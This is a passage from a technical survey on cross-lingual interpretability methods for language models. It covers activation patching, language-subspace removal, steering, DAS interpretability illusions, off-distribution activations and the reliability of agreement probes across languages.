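In the pairs where only the successful run translates into English, the patch's effect was measured as the gain in chrF++ against the correct English translation. This metric scores overlap in character sequences and words. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matching donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the unrelated one. An unrelated sentence cannot supply the right content, so the model evidently produced this gain by taking the content from its own prompt and writing it in English. An average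 of all successful donors did the same, with a gain of 31.8 points at layer 16. Without the unrelated donor, the matching donor's gain would look like successful transfer of meaning.

Content started to transfer one layer later. In pairs that share a target language, where no switch is possible, the matching donor improved the translation by 1.79 points at layer 17 and the unrelated donor worsened it by 2.35. On a reading-comprehension test, the matching donor raised accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated donor stayed near 0.25, the score for guessing. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in two other models.

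Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found that a patch can raise translation scores without improving the model's ability to translate. They applied Dumas and colleagues' averaged patches to EuroLLM-1.7B at 26 points during its training, with 256 pairs of concepts, and often got better translations with the patch than without it. When they read the outputs, they found that some of the gains came from changes in behaviour. The unpatched model tended to copy French words that also exist in English, answering "coin" where the dataset expected "corner". A patch can raise the score by making the model translate instead of copy, or by making it choose a different sense of an ambiguous word.

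### Projecting out an estimated language subspace

An obvious fix is to estimate where the model represents language identity and remove it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language identity this removes and how it affects the output in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill below) and GLM-Z1.

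They estimated the subspaces from 7,500 English competition problems and machine translations of them into ten other languages. One method averages the activations for each language and keeps the main directions in which the eleven averages differ (at most ten). For each problem, the other method subtracts the average activation over its translations, scales the differences to equal length, and keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then tested the subspaces on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems professionally translated into the same eleven languages.

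At the middle layer where the subspaces captured the least, ten directions from the language averages captured 24.0 to 44.8% of the squared length of the difference between two translations of the same problem, depending on the model. Ten directions from the within-problem method captured 29.6 to 46.2%. In two of the models, the ten directions of greatest overall variance, found without language labels, captured slightly more than those from the language averages.

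Punglia and colleagues next projected out ten directions and tested how well probes could identify the language from the edited activations. They trained one probe on the original activations (the frozen probe) and another on the edited activations (the refitted probe). They kept all translations of a problem in the same fold, so that no probe saw a test problem in another language during training. Accuracy with shuffled labels was about 9%.

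| Model | Frozen probe, language subspace removed | Frozen probe, top-variance directions removed | Frozen probe, random directions removed | Refitted probe, language subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |

The frozen probe's collapse in three of the four models does not show that the edit removed language, though many researchers would read it that way. The refitted probe still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy at every layer, subspace size and strength tested, including subspaces of 100 directions. Jiang found the same recovery in small sequence models. The collapse was not specific to language either, since removing the top-variance directions did similar damage.

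This result concerns only presence, but it undermines a common claim about concept directions. Projecting a language subspace out of a number direction does not establish that the remaining direction is free of language information, particularly if the only check is a frozen language classifier.

### Better accuracy in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues then edited activations while Qwen2.5-7B answered the MGSM problems. Their design follows a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, which strengthens the language subspace near the output and weakens it in the middle layers, on the theory that language variation in the middle layers disturbs the reasoning. They tried 37 combinations of subspace, size, strength and removal method. For each, they measured accuracy, fidelity (the share of answers in the language of the problem) and joint accuracy (the share both correct and in that language).

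| Setting | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Most accurate edit (ten directions, half strength) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Edit with best joint accuracy (one direction) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate edit raised accuracy by 2.95 points but lowered joint accuracy by 8.80 points, because correct answers in the wrong language rose from 0.18% to 11.93% of all responses. If a study reported only accuracy, this result would appear to support the theory that language variation disturbs reasoning.

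Removing a single direction improved joint accuracy by 1.60 points, but this result is fragile. Punglia and colleagues picked the best of 37 settings on the same problems they used to evaluate it, and only three settings beat the baseline. The accuracy gains may also come from more answers finishing within the 512-token limit. Without any edit, 78.8% of the Telugu answers and 36.8% of the Bengali ones reached that limit, and an edit that moves such answers into a language that needs fewer tokens could let more of them finish.

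As a control, Punglia and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the activations. The problem stayed in its own language, but the eight worked examples and the cue for the answer were in English or Chinese. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over nine languages.

| Model | English prompt: accuracy | English prompt: joint | Chinese prompt: accuracy | Chinese prompt: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
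| Qwen2.5 | +1.78 | −40.49 | +3.42 | −58.22 |
| Qwen3, thinking | +1.87 | −65.24 | −1.73 | −63.16 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | +1.42 | −53.29 | +0.36 | −37.87 |
| R1-Distill | +1.07 | −6.71 | +2.58 | −9.47 |
| GLM-Z1 | +6.53 | −55.73 | −0.27 | −52.76 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the ten cases, and joint accuracy fell in all ten. Changing the language alone can therefore produce gains as large as those from the activation edit. This does not prove that the edit works the same way, but the 11.93% of correct answers in the wrong language suggest that it often does.

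The gain does not require the model to answer in another language. When Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples for GLM-Z1 and added an instruction to answer in the problem's language, accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62% and fidelity from 94.53% to 97.02%. The size of this benefit is doubtful because joint accuracy rose from 70.44% to 72.49% in one run but fell from 73.78% to 72.04% in another. The instruction clearly reverses the drop to about 15% joint accuracy caused by the switched prompt, but it may not improve on the original prompt.

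The experiments cover only mathematics, and only one model received the activation edits. Zhao and colleagues reported gains in both accuracy and fidelity for Qwen2.5, but they tuned the strengths separately for each language, so the new results do not refute theirs.

### Whether language directions are causal and separable

The offset can affect steering because later layers respond to it. In Srivastav's experiments, the language direction also worked from Chinese to English. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.001, while random directions of the same length left it at 0.866. Steering could also turn English into Spanish and Spanish into English. These languages share a script, so the direction encodes more than the writing system. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the output language, plain differences of means steered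 better than directions from two more elaborate statistical methods. A pooled difference of means that contains an offset therefore contains something close to the best-performing direction for switching the language.

Steering can change the language of a response without changing its content. Llama-3.2-1B refused a harmful request in Spanish, and when Srivastav steered it towards English, it still refused, but in English. This is only one example, but it fits Dumas and colleagues' finding that a patch can change language without changing the concept. Removing language is harder than adding it. Ablating one language direction did not fully suppress Spanish, which suggests that the model encodes language redundantly, as Punglia and colleagues' refitted probes also indicate.

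Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked at how separate language directions are from each other. They took eight Germanic and Romance languages, formed all 28 pairs, and estimated a direction for each pair from the output vectors of translated words in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured overlap with an inner product that corrects for correlations across the vocabulary,

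$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors. On this measure, most pairs of directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Where they overlapped, the languages involved tended to be related.

Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence on its own. The exceptions are more informative. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. A language direction can thus include a feature that other languages have too, and removing the language direction from a concept direction may remove part of that feature.

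Adding these directions to the activation shifted the odds of individual words as expected but gave little control over longer output. Srivastav got much stronger control, probably because he tried every layer and much larger steering strengths. Marinov and colleagues studied only Latin-script languages and directions at the model's output, so their result does not show that number and language can be separated in the middle layers, where most cross-lingual experiments intervene.

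### Matched translations

If every sentence appears in every language, each class has the same mix of languages and the offset cancels. Matched translations also help to estimate the offset, because if the English sentences are news and the Hindi ones are film reviews, the difference between the language averages also reflects their difference in topic. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) avoids this by averaging each language over the same translated texts and subtracting the average over all languages, which leaves the offset in the sense used here.

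The matching is never perfect, because translation changes the number of tokens, the word order and sometimes the meaning. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) therefore discards pairs with many untranslatable names, pairs that consist mostly of code or web addresses, prompts that name the output language, and pairs of very different length. For grammatical concepts, even a good translation can change the label. "Father goes" has a singular verb in English, but its usual Hindi translation, *pitājī jāte haiṃ*, has a plural verb because Hindi uses the plural for a respected person. Copying the English label to the Hindi sentence would put it in the wrong class.

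### Within-language differences

Researchers can also average the within-language differences, which requires no translations. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) averages directions scaled to equal length and leaves out the target language when testing transfer. In all four models, steering increased the share of outputs that met the paper's joint success criterion, but the text became less coherent.

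The method does not remove the interaction, and it is noisier when one language has few examples. Suppose English has 500 sentences per class and Hindi has 20, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The English difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2/500 = 0.004\sigma^2$, and the Hindi difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2/20 = 0.1\sigma^2$. Their equal-weight average has a variance of $0.026\sigma^2$, 6.5 times that of the English difference alone. Weighting by sample size reduces the noise but pulls the direction towards English, including its interaction.

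### Scoring language and content together

Cleaner directions don't help with whole-state patching, so the researcher has to record separately, for each output, whether the concept changed as intended and whether the language stayed the same. In the agreement example, a change from *jātā* to *jāte* succeeds on both measures, while a change from *jātā* to *are* succeeds for number but fails for language. A single joint score would group the second case with interventions that did nothing.

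The language of the answer can matter even in studies without interventions. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models judge their own answers. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, English questions seemed to give an advantage. When the analysis kept only answers in the requested language, the advantage was associated with the language of the answer instead of the language of the question.

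Automatic language detection is unreliable for short or closely related outputs. Punglia and colleagues required at least eight letters for languages in Latin script and counted an answer as a failure when they could not identify its language. Qian and Scherrer distinguished Norwegian from Swedish by letters that occur in only one of them, such as *ø* and *ö*. A single verb form is often too short for either approach. An agreement experiment can instead track the probabilities of four verb forms, the singular and plural in each language. Dumas and colleagues similarly added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all known translations of a word. This works only if the lists of translations are complete and do not share first tokens. Körner and colleagues scored whole words because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", can begin with the same token.

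## Interventions that create activations the model does not produce

The mixed direction in the earlier steering example pushed a Hindi plural far beyond any real Hindi sentence on the language axis. Later layers may respond to such an activation in ways unrelated to how the model normally works. Even a swap that inserts only values from real sentences can produce an off-distribution activation.

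### How a swap leaves the range of real activations

Grant and colleagues show this with a circle. Suppose the activations of one class, such as plural subjects, fill a disc of radius $r$ around their average. Take a donor at $(r, 0)$ and a base at $(0, r)$, measured from the centre, so that both lie on the edge. Copying the donor's first coordinate into the base gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

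$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

Real subjects have each of these two values, but no real subject has both at once.

The argument shows only that some swaps must leave the disc. If subjects are spread evenly across the disc, swapping one coordinate between two random subjects lands outside it only about 9% of the time. Grant and colleagues also prove that a shape avoids the problem completely exactly when every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own swaps with a similar idea. It looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, arguing that their values can then combine almost freely.

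Mixing two languages probably makes impossible combinations more common, because languages differ in both the average and the spread of their activations. Suppose the number coordinate averages 2 for singulars and 6 for plurals in English, but −1 and 1 in Hindi, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both languages. Copying the English plural value into a Hindi sentence sets the coordinate to 6, which is 10 standard deviations above the Hindi plural average. A researcher can first convert the value to the Hindi scale. The English plural average lies half the singular-plural gap above the English midpoint, and the same position in Hindi is 1.

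Converting one coordinate doesn't repair its relation to the others. Two coordinates can vary independently within each language and still depend on each other across languages, if both shift when the language changes. The rest of a Hindi activation also still marks it as Hindi, as Punglia and colleagues showed with refitted probes. Grant and colleagues did not compare languages, so the claim that mixing them increases divergence is inferred from the geometry, not measured.

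### What three common methods do to activations

Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions move activations from real ones with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to turn it into the other. If the real activations lie at 0 and 2 and the altered ones at 1 and 3, the distance is 1. The baseline was the distance between two sets of real activations. They tested three methods:

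- For mean-difference patching, they replicated an experiment on how Llama-3-8B-Instruct links entities to their attributes. They added a difference of means in 100 contexts, at four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
- For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
- For DAS, they took 1,000 swaps from a published experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. It used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

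In all three cases, the altered activations lay further from the real ones than the baseline did. The autoencoder result is perhaps the most surprising, because a reconstruction is meant to leave the activations unchanged. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method and some of these interventions change behaviour very accurately.

### When divergence is harmless

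A change does no harm to the output if later layers ignore it. Let the next layer multiply the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $v$ lies in the null space of $W$, meaning that $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

The activation $h + v$ may be unlike anything the model produces, but the layer's result is the same.

Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the model uses. Suppose a verb's form depends only on the sign of a coordinate that encodes grammatical number, and plural subjects have a value of 1 in short sentences and 3 in long ones. Copying the 1 into a long sentence creates a combination that the model never produces, but the sign is still positive, so the verb stays plural.

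Grant and colleagues point out that whether a change to the activations is harmless depends on the claim a researcher is making. If the change cancels out by the end of the network, that supports the claim that the output doesn't depend on it. But the change may still alter a layer in between, so a claim about that layer could be wrong.

### When divergence opens a dormant pathway

Their harmful case is a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. Three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 when its input is negative, compute

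$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \end{aligned}$$

and the network answers A when $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Each class has two kinds of real activation. The average for A minus the average for B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
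| A, one kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, other kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, one kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, other kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of both kinds of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

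Adding the difference of means turns both kinds of B into A, so the intervention appears to succeed every time. But the network answers A for the activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) only through $u_3$, which is 0 for every real activation, so the success is no evidence of how the network recognises A.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered activation onto the region between real A activations. The unit $u_3$ then becomes inactive and the answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the projected activation is the average of the two kinds of A, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. A projection can therefore also make an intervention fail by blending real activations into one the model does not produce.

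A dormant pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network with a third answer, C, the altered activation produces A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Real activations never produce C when the context value is below 1. Language is a context in this sense, so a direction that passes every test on English sentences could have a different effect on Hindi sentences.

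### Training swaps to stay close to real activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second training goal to DAS. If a swap should turn a singular subject into a plural one and leave everything else unchanged, they average real activations with exactly those properties and call the average a counterfactual latent, $h_{CL}$. The loss penalises the distance between the altered activation $\hat h$ and this target:

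$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

They multiply it by a weight and add it to the usual loss, which depends only on whether the output is correct. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the subspaces found to matter, on an artificial task with ten classes and 18-dimensional activations. Training on this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy was 0.999 compared with 0.997. The new loss gave higher accuracy when they learned a subspace on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar classes was about 0.03 lower for each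 0.1 increase in the distance. The advantage is small, and it comes from an artificial task. They also warn that lower divergence does not rule out a dormant pathway.

In cross-lingual work, the targets would be averages of real Hindi activations, and computing them would require labelled Hindi data. A subspace trained on these targets is partly fitted to Hindi, so if it changes Hindi verbs, that is weaker evidence of transfer from English.

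### A dormant unit that imitates the real mechanism

DAS can also find a direction that works only because it combines two unrelated ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

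The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, since it is always 0 on real inputs but would change the output if it were nonzero. Only $h_3$ both varies with the input and affects the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the donor input 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as it should. Patching $h_1$ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and the output 1, and patching $h_2$ alone changes nothing because both values are 0. Now patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units:

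1. The base's coordinate along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the donor's is $5/\sqrt{2}$, so they differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

The patch has exactly the same effect as patching $h_3$, even though it doesn't change $h_3$. The disconnected unit has different values on the two inputs, and patching along the direction transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit.

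Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They used DAS to learn two directions for which name came first, one in the feed-forward network at layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. Then they split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that does not. For the feed-forward network, the second part lies in the null space of the output matrix, which has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. In the table, 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name, and a higher value means it made the model prefer the wrong one on average.

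| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part that later computation depends on | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, although that part does nothing by itself. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Both tests used names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect than the original after replacing the feed-forward weights with random matrices, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the layer has learned. They expect such directions in every feed-forward network that lies between two components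 exchanging a signal through the residual stream.

### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a faithful direction should avoid directions that the next layer ignores, since activations normally vary in those directions too. In the three-unit network, the direction of the real mechanism, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the next layer ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which the output depends on. Patching along the second part from 5 into 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would classify the real mechanism as an illusion.

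This objection depends on how the test scales the two parts. Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that the original code rescales each part to unit length. In this network, that removes the loss, because patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives exactly 5, whereas the footnote says rescaling makes the loss larger. The rescaled test still can't separate the two directions, though, because the illusory direction has the same relevant part and also gives 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the real mechanism. The network has a single output, so only one direction matters and the relevant part of every split becomes the same vector after rescaling. GPT-2's feed-forward network passes on 768 dimensions, which gives the test far more room to distinguish directions.

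Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction in the feed-forward network changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a log-odds measure can show a large effect when almost nothing has changed. If a patch reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that shifts the log-odds by half is important. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on one pair of facts at a time. Wu and colleagues fairly object that a direction found this way may not generalise to other facts.

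The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions and changed 70% of predictions in the residual stream but only 4% in the feed-forward network, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They disagree on whether a direction that depends on the ignored part is informative about the model. Both groups note that the toy network can be rewritten as $x - x + x$, in which the supposedly illusory direction carries one copy of $x$. On this view, the patch changes a real signal that another signal normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in trained models, and the random-weights result supports them.

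Later papers have mostly supported Makelov and colleagues. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats their illusion as a special case of combining any two causally unrelated directions, a combination that need not involve a null space. One of its examples is grammatical agreement, where number and gender vary independently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends testing the disconnected and dormant parts separately and weakening the claim if the natural pathway doesn't account for the effect.

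In cross-lingual work, a patch that works through a dormant unit is not evidence of use, because real input never activates that unit. This holds even if the patch reveals something true about the network.

### False success with a foreign direction

A pathway can be dormant in one language and active in another. For example, let $n$ be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and suppose the activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ is $(n, n, 0)$ for English subjects and $(n, 0, n)$ for Hindi subjects. In both languages, the model's support for a plural verb is $2h_2 + h_3$. The coordinate $h_1$ encodes grammatical number in both languages but doesn't affect the verb. The coordinate $h_2$ affects the verb in English but is always 0 in Hindi.

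The English difference of means points along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe along $v$ labels every Hindi subject correctly, because $h_1$ alone gives the right sign. Copying the coordinate along $v$ from a Hindi plural into a Hindi singular changes $(-1, 0, -1)$ to $(0, 1, -1)$. This raises support for the plural from −1 to 1, the same value as for a real Hindi plural. The probe and the intervention therefore both transfer perfectly, even though the English route through $h_2$ plays no part in Hindi agreement on real text.

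Projection ablation doesn't expose the error. Removing $v$ from the Hindi plural (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and support falls from 1 to 0. The ablation appears to confirm that Hindi depends on the English direction, but support falls to 0 only because $h_2$ becomes negative.

The size of a transfer effect can't show whether two languages share a mechanism or the intervention created activations the model does not normally produce. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steering with directions from other languages raised the success rate from 12.1% to 20.4% on average over 408 comparisons, and a foreign direction sometimes matched or beat the target language's own. When a foreign direction beats the native one, the native direction may have been a poorer estimate, or the foreign one may work through a pathway that is dormant in the target language. Researchers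 should check for the second possibility.

### False failure after damage

The opposite error occurs when an intervention damages the activation so much that the model can't express the concept even though it uses the direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, show how this can happen in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and these averages form a ring with the days in order.

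A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across the ring of weekday activations. If the ring were a perfect circle, the line's midpoint would lie at 22% of the radius from the centre, where no real activation occurs. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along straight lines, the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. When they followed the curve through the average activations instead, the probability moved steadily from one day to the next. Distances along the curve also tracked differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages.

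Grammatical number has only two values, so they don't form a ring that a push could cut across, but a push can still end where no real subject's activation lies. In the earlier example, the push from singular to plural is 4 units long in English but should be only 2 in Hindi. Applying the English push to a Hindi singular moves it from −1 to 3, well past the Hindi plurals at 1.

Normalisation can then weaken the rest of the activation. Suppose a second coordinate, with a value of 3, carries the information about which verb the sentence needs. Dividing (−1, 3) by its length gives this coordinate a value of 0.95. A push of 4 changes the activation to (3, 3) and lowers the normalised value to 0.71. A push of 12 changes it to (11, 3) and lowers the value to 0.26, so the model may no longer produce the right verb in either form. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values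 by up to 15, so pushes of this kind are not rare. An experiment that counts switches from *jātā* to *jāte* would record a failure, even though the number signal had reached the later layers.

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* hypothesises that keeping the activation's original length helps prevent collapse. Shrinking (11, 3) to its original length gives (3.05, 0.83), which has the same proportions, so a layer that normalises its input first receives the same values with or without rescaling. Rescaling may still help further on, because without it, what the later layers add to the stream would be small compared with the inflated vector.

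### Checking the altered activation

The simplest check compares the length of the altered activations with that of real ones in the target language. It detects interventions that push activations too far, but not those that open dormant pathways. The altered Hindi activation (0, 1, −1) has a length of 1.41, the same as every real Hindi activation in that example. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that, in general, a swap along one direction never changes the activation by more than the full difference between donor and base, so it can open a dormant pathway while the activation stays within the normal scale.

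The distance to the nearest real activation is more informative. The reference set should contain only real target-language activations with the intended value, such as Hindi plurals, because if it includes English, an activation could look normal when it only resembles English ones. The altered activation (0, 1, −1) is 2.45 away from the real Hindi plural and 1.41 from the singular, so it is closer to the singular it started from than to the plural it should imitate. The baseline is the distance from a held-out Hindi plural to its nearest neighbour. Both distances should be measured with the same number of reference sentences, since nearest neighbours are further away in smaller samples, which matters for languages with little data.

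Neighbour distances can miss a loss of variety. If an intervention moves every subject's activation to that of the same real plural subject, each altered activation exactly matches a natural one, but the altered set no longer varies as natural activations do. The earth mover's distance detects this because it compares whole sets of activations.

Grant and colleagues also propose a test, which they describe as approximate, for whether a divergence is harmless. The researcher finds the nearest real activations of the intended class, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part of the altered activation that lies off this surface. The researcher then adds this part to many real activations and checks whether the output changes. The test can miss a false success. In the Hindi example, the difference between the altered activation and the real plural is (−1, 1, −2), which changes support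 for the plural by $2 \cdot 1 - 2 = 0$. The test would classify this divergence as harmless because the dormant pathway produces exactly the right output.

### Checking the output at several strengths

To detect a false failure, a researcher can steer at many strengths and track whether the output remains normal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) records how far the activation has moved along the intended direction, the total size of the change, the length of the response, and how natural the text appears to the unsteered model. For a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, naturalness is the cross-entropy

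$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}),$$

where $P$ comes from the model without steering. Perplexity is $e^H$. For example, a cross-entropy of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4. Many models find ordinary Hindi text less predictable than English, so the comparison should be with unsteered Hindi output.

Agreement experiments often measure a single verb, for which perplexity is not very informative. They can instead track the total probability of all valid verb forms. If this total falls from 0.9 to 0.1 before the balance between singular and plural changes, the intervention has damaged the output, and the null result doesn't show that the direction is unused. If the total stays high and the balance doesn't change at any strength up to the one at which Hindi's own direction works, the null result is much more credible. However, fluent output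 doesn't rule out a false success, because a dormant pathway can produce a normal verb.

### Splitting the direction

Detecting a false success requires checking the direction itself. In a feed-forward network, the researcher can split the direction into the part in the null space of the output matrix and the remainder, then patch along each alone. The residual stream has no such division, because the later attention heads together depend on every dimension. Makelov and colleagues therefore based the division on only the three heads known to move the right name to the output, which depend on 192 of the 768 dimensions. The learned residual-stream direction had 91% of its length in those 192 dimensions, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

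For Hindi agreement, the relevant heads are those that affect the Hindi verb. Using the heads that affect the English verb could give the wrong split if the languages have separate late components.

The researcher should then measure whether the part that drives the effect varies in real target-language text. In the constructed example, $v$ divides into $h_1$, which later layers ignore, and $h_2$, which they depend on. Swapping either coordinate between two Hindi sentences leaves the verb unchanged, and $h_2$ has the same value in Hindi singulars and plurals, which shows that the apparent success was false. Measuring real text matters most for steering, because steering along $h_2$ alone would still make the Hindi verb plural.

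Makelov and colleagues recommend running subspace searches in the residual stream, since no earlier component can bypass a patch there. This reduces the risk within one language but offers less protection across languages, because the coordinate $h_2$ could be a residual-stream direction that the model uses in English and never activates in Hindi.

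## Scores, baselines and unreliable probes that distort comparisons between languages

Even when an intervention keeps activations within their natural range, it can seem to transfer badly because the probe, baseline or score is less reliable in one language than in the other. Rahbar's study of subject-verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B is the clearest example.

Rahbar trained a logistic regression probe in each of seventeen languages on the middle layer's activation at the verb. Each probe was trained on 180 minimal pairs (163 for Basque), which are pairs of sentences that differ only in an agreement error. For all 272 ordered pairs of languages, Rahbar compared the accuracy of the transferred probe with the languages' distance in URIEL, a database of typological features. On URIEL's syntactic measure, English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

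Transfer accuracy fell as the distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. This may partly reflect weak probes rather than less shared grammar, because the probes' accuracy in their own languages also fell with distance from the rest of the sample, with a correlation of −0.74. Own-language accuracy averaged 0.729 and reached 0.901 for Finnish, but four probes did no better than guessing: Arabic (0.497), Turkish (0.493), Urdu (0.433) and Hindi (0.375). A probe that cannot detect agreement errors in Hindi cannot test whether the model shares grammar between Hindi and English. These four languages are the source in 64 of the 272 pairs, and the source or the target in 116.

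A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failures, since the Basque probe had the least data and scored 0.755. Rahbar suggests three other possible causes: less pretraining text in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic; words that split into many tokens; and a real difference in how the model encodes agreement. The Hindi score is suspicious because it is 2.7 standard errors below chance. Rahbar suspects inverted labels or a wrongly located verb. Inverting every label would not lower the score, because the probe would be trained and tested on the same inverted labels, so an inversion would have to affect only some sentences. Leaving Hindi out barely changes the transfer trend, from −0.657 to −0.664.

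### Why dropping the failed probes does not settle the question

Without the four languages, 156 pairs remain, the correlation weakens to −0.47, and the share of variance that distance explains falls from 43% to 22%. Removing these languages also narrows the range of distances, because they are the first, third, fourth and fifth most distant of the seventeen. A narrower range weakens a correlation even if every probe works perfectly, so the drop doesn't show that bad probes produced half of the trend.

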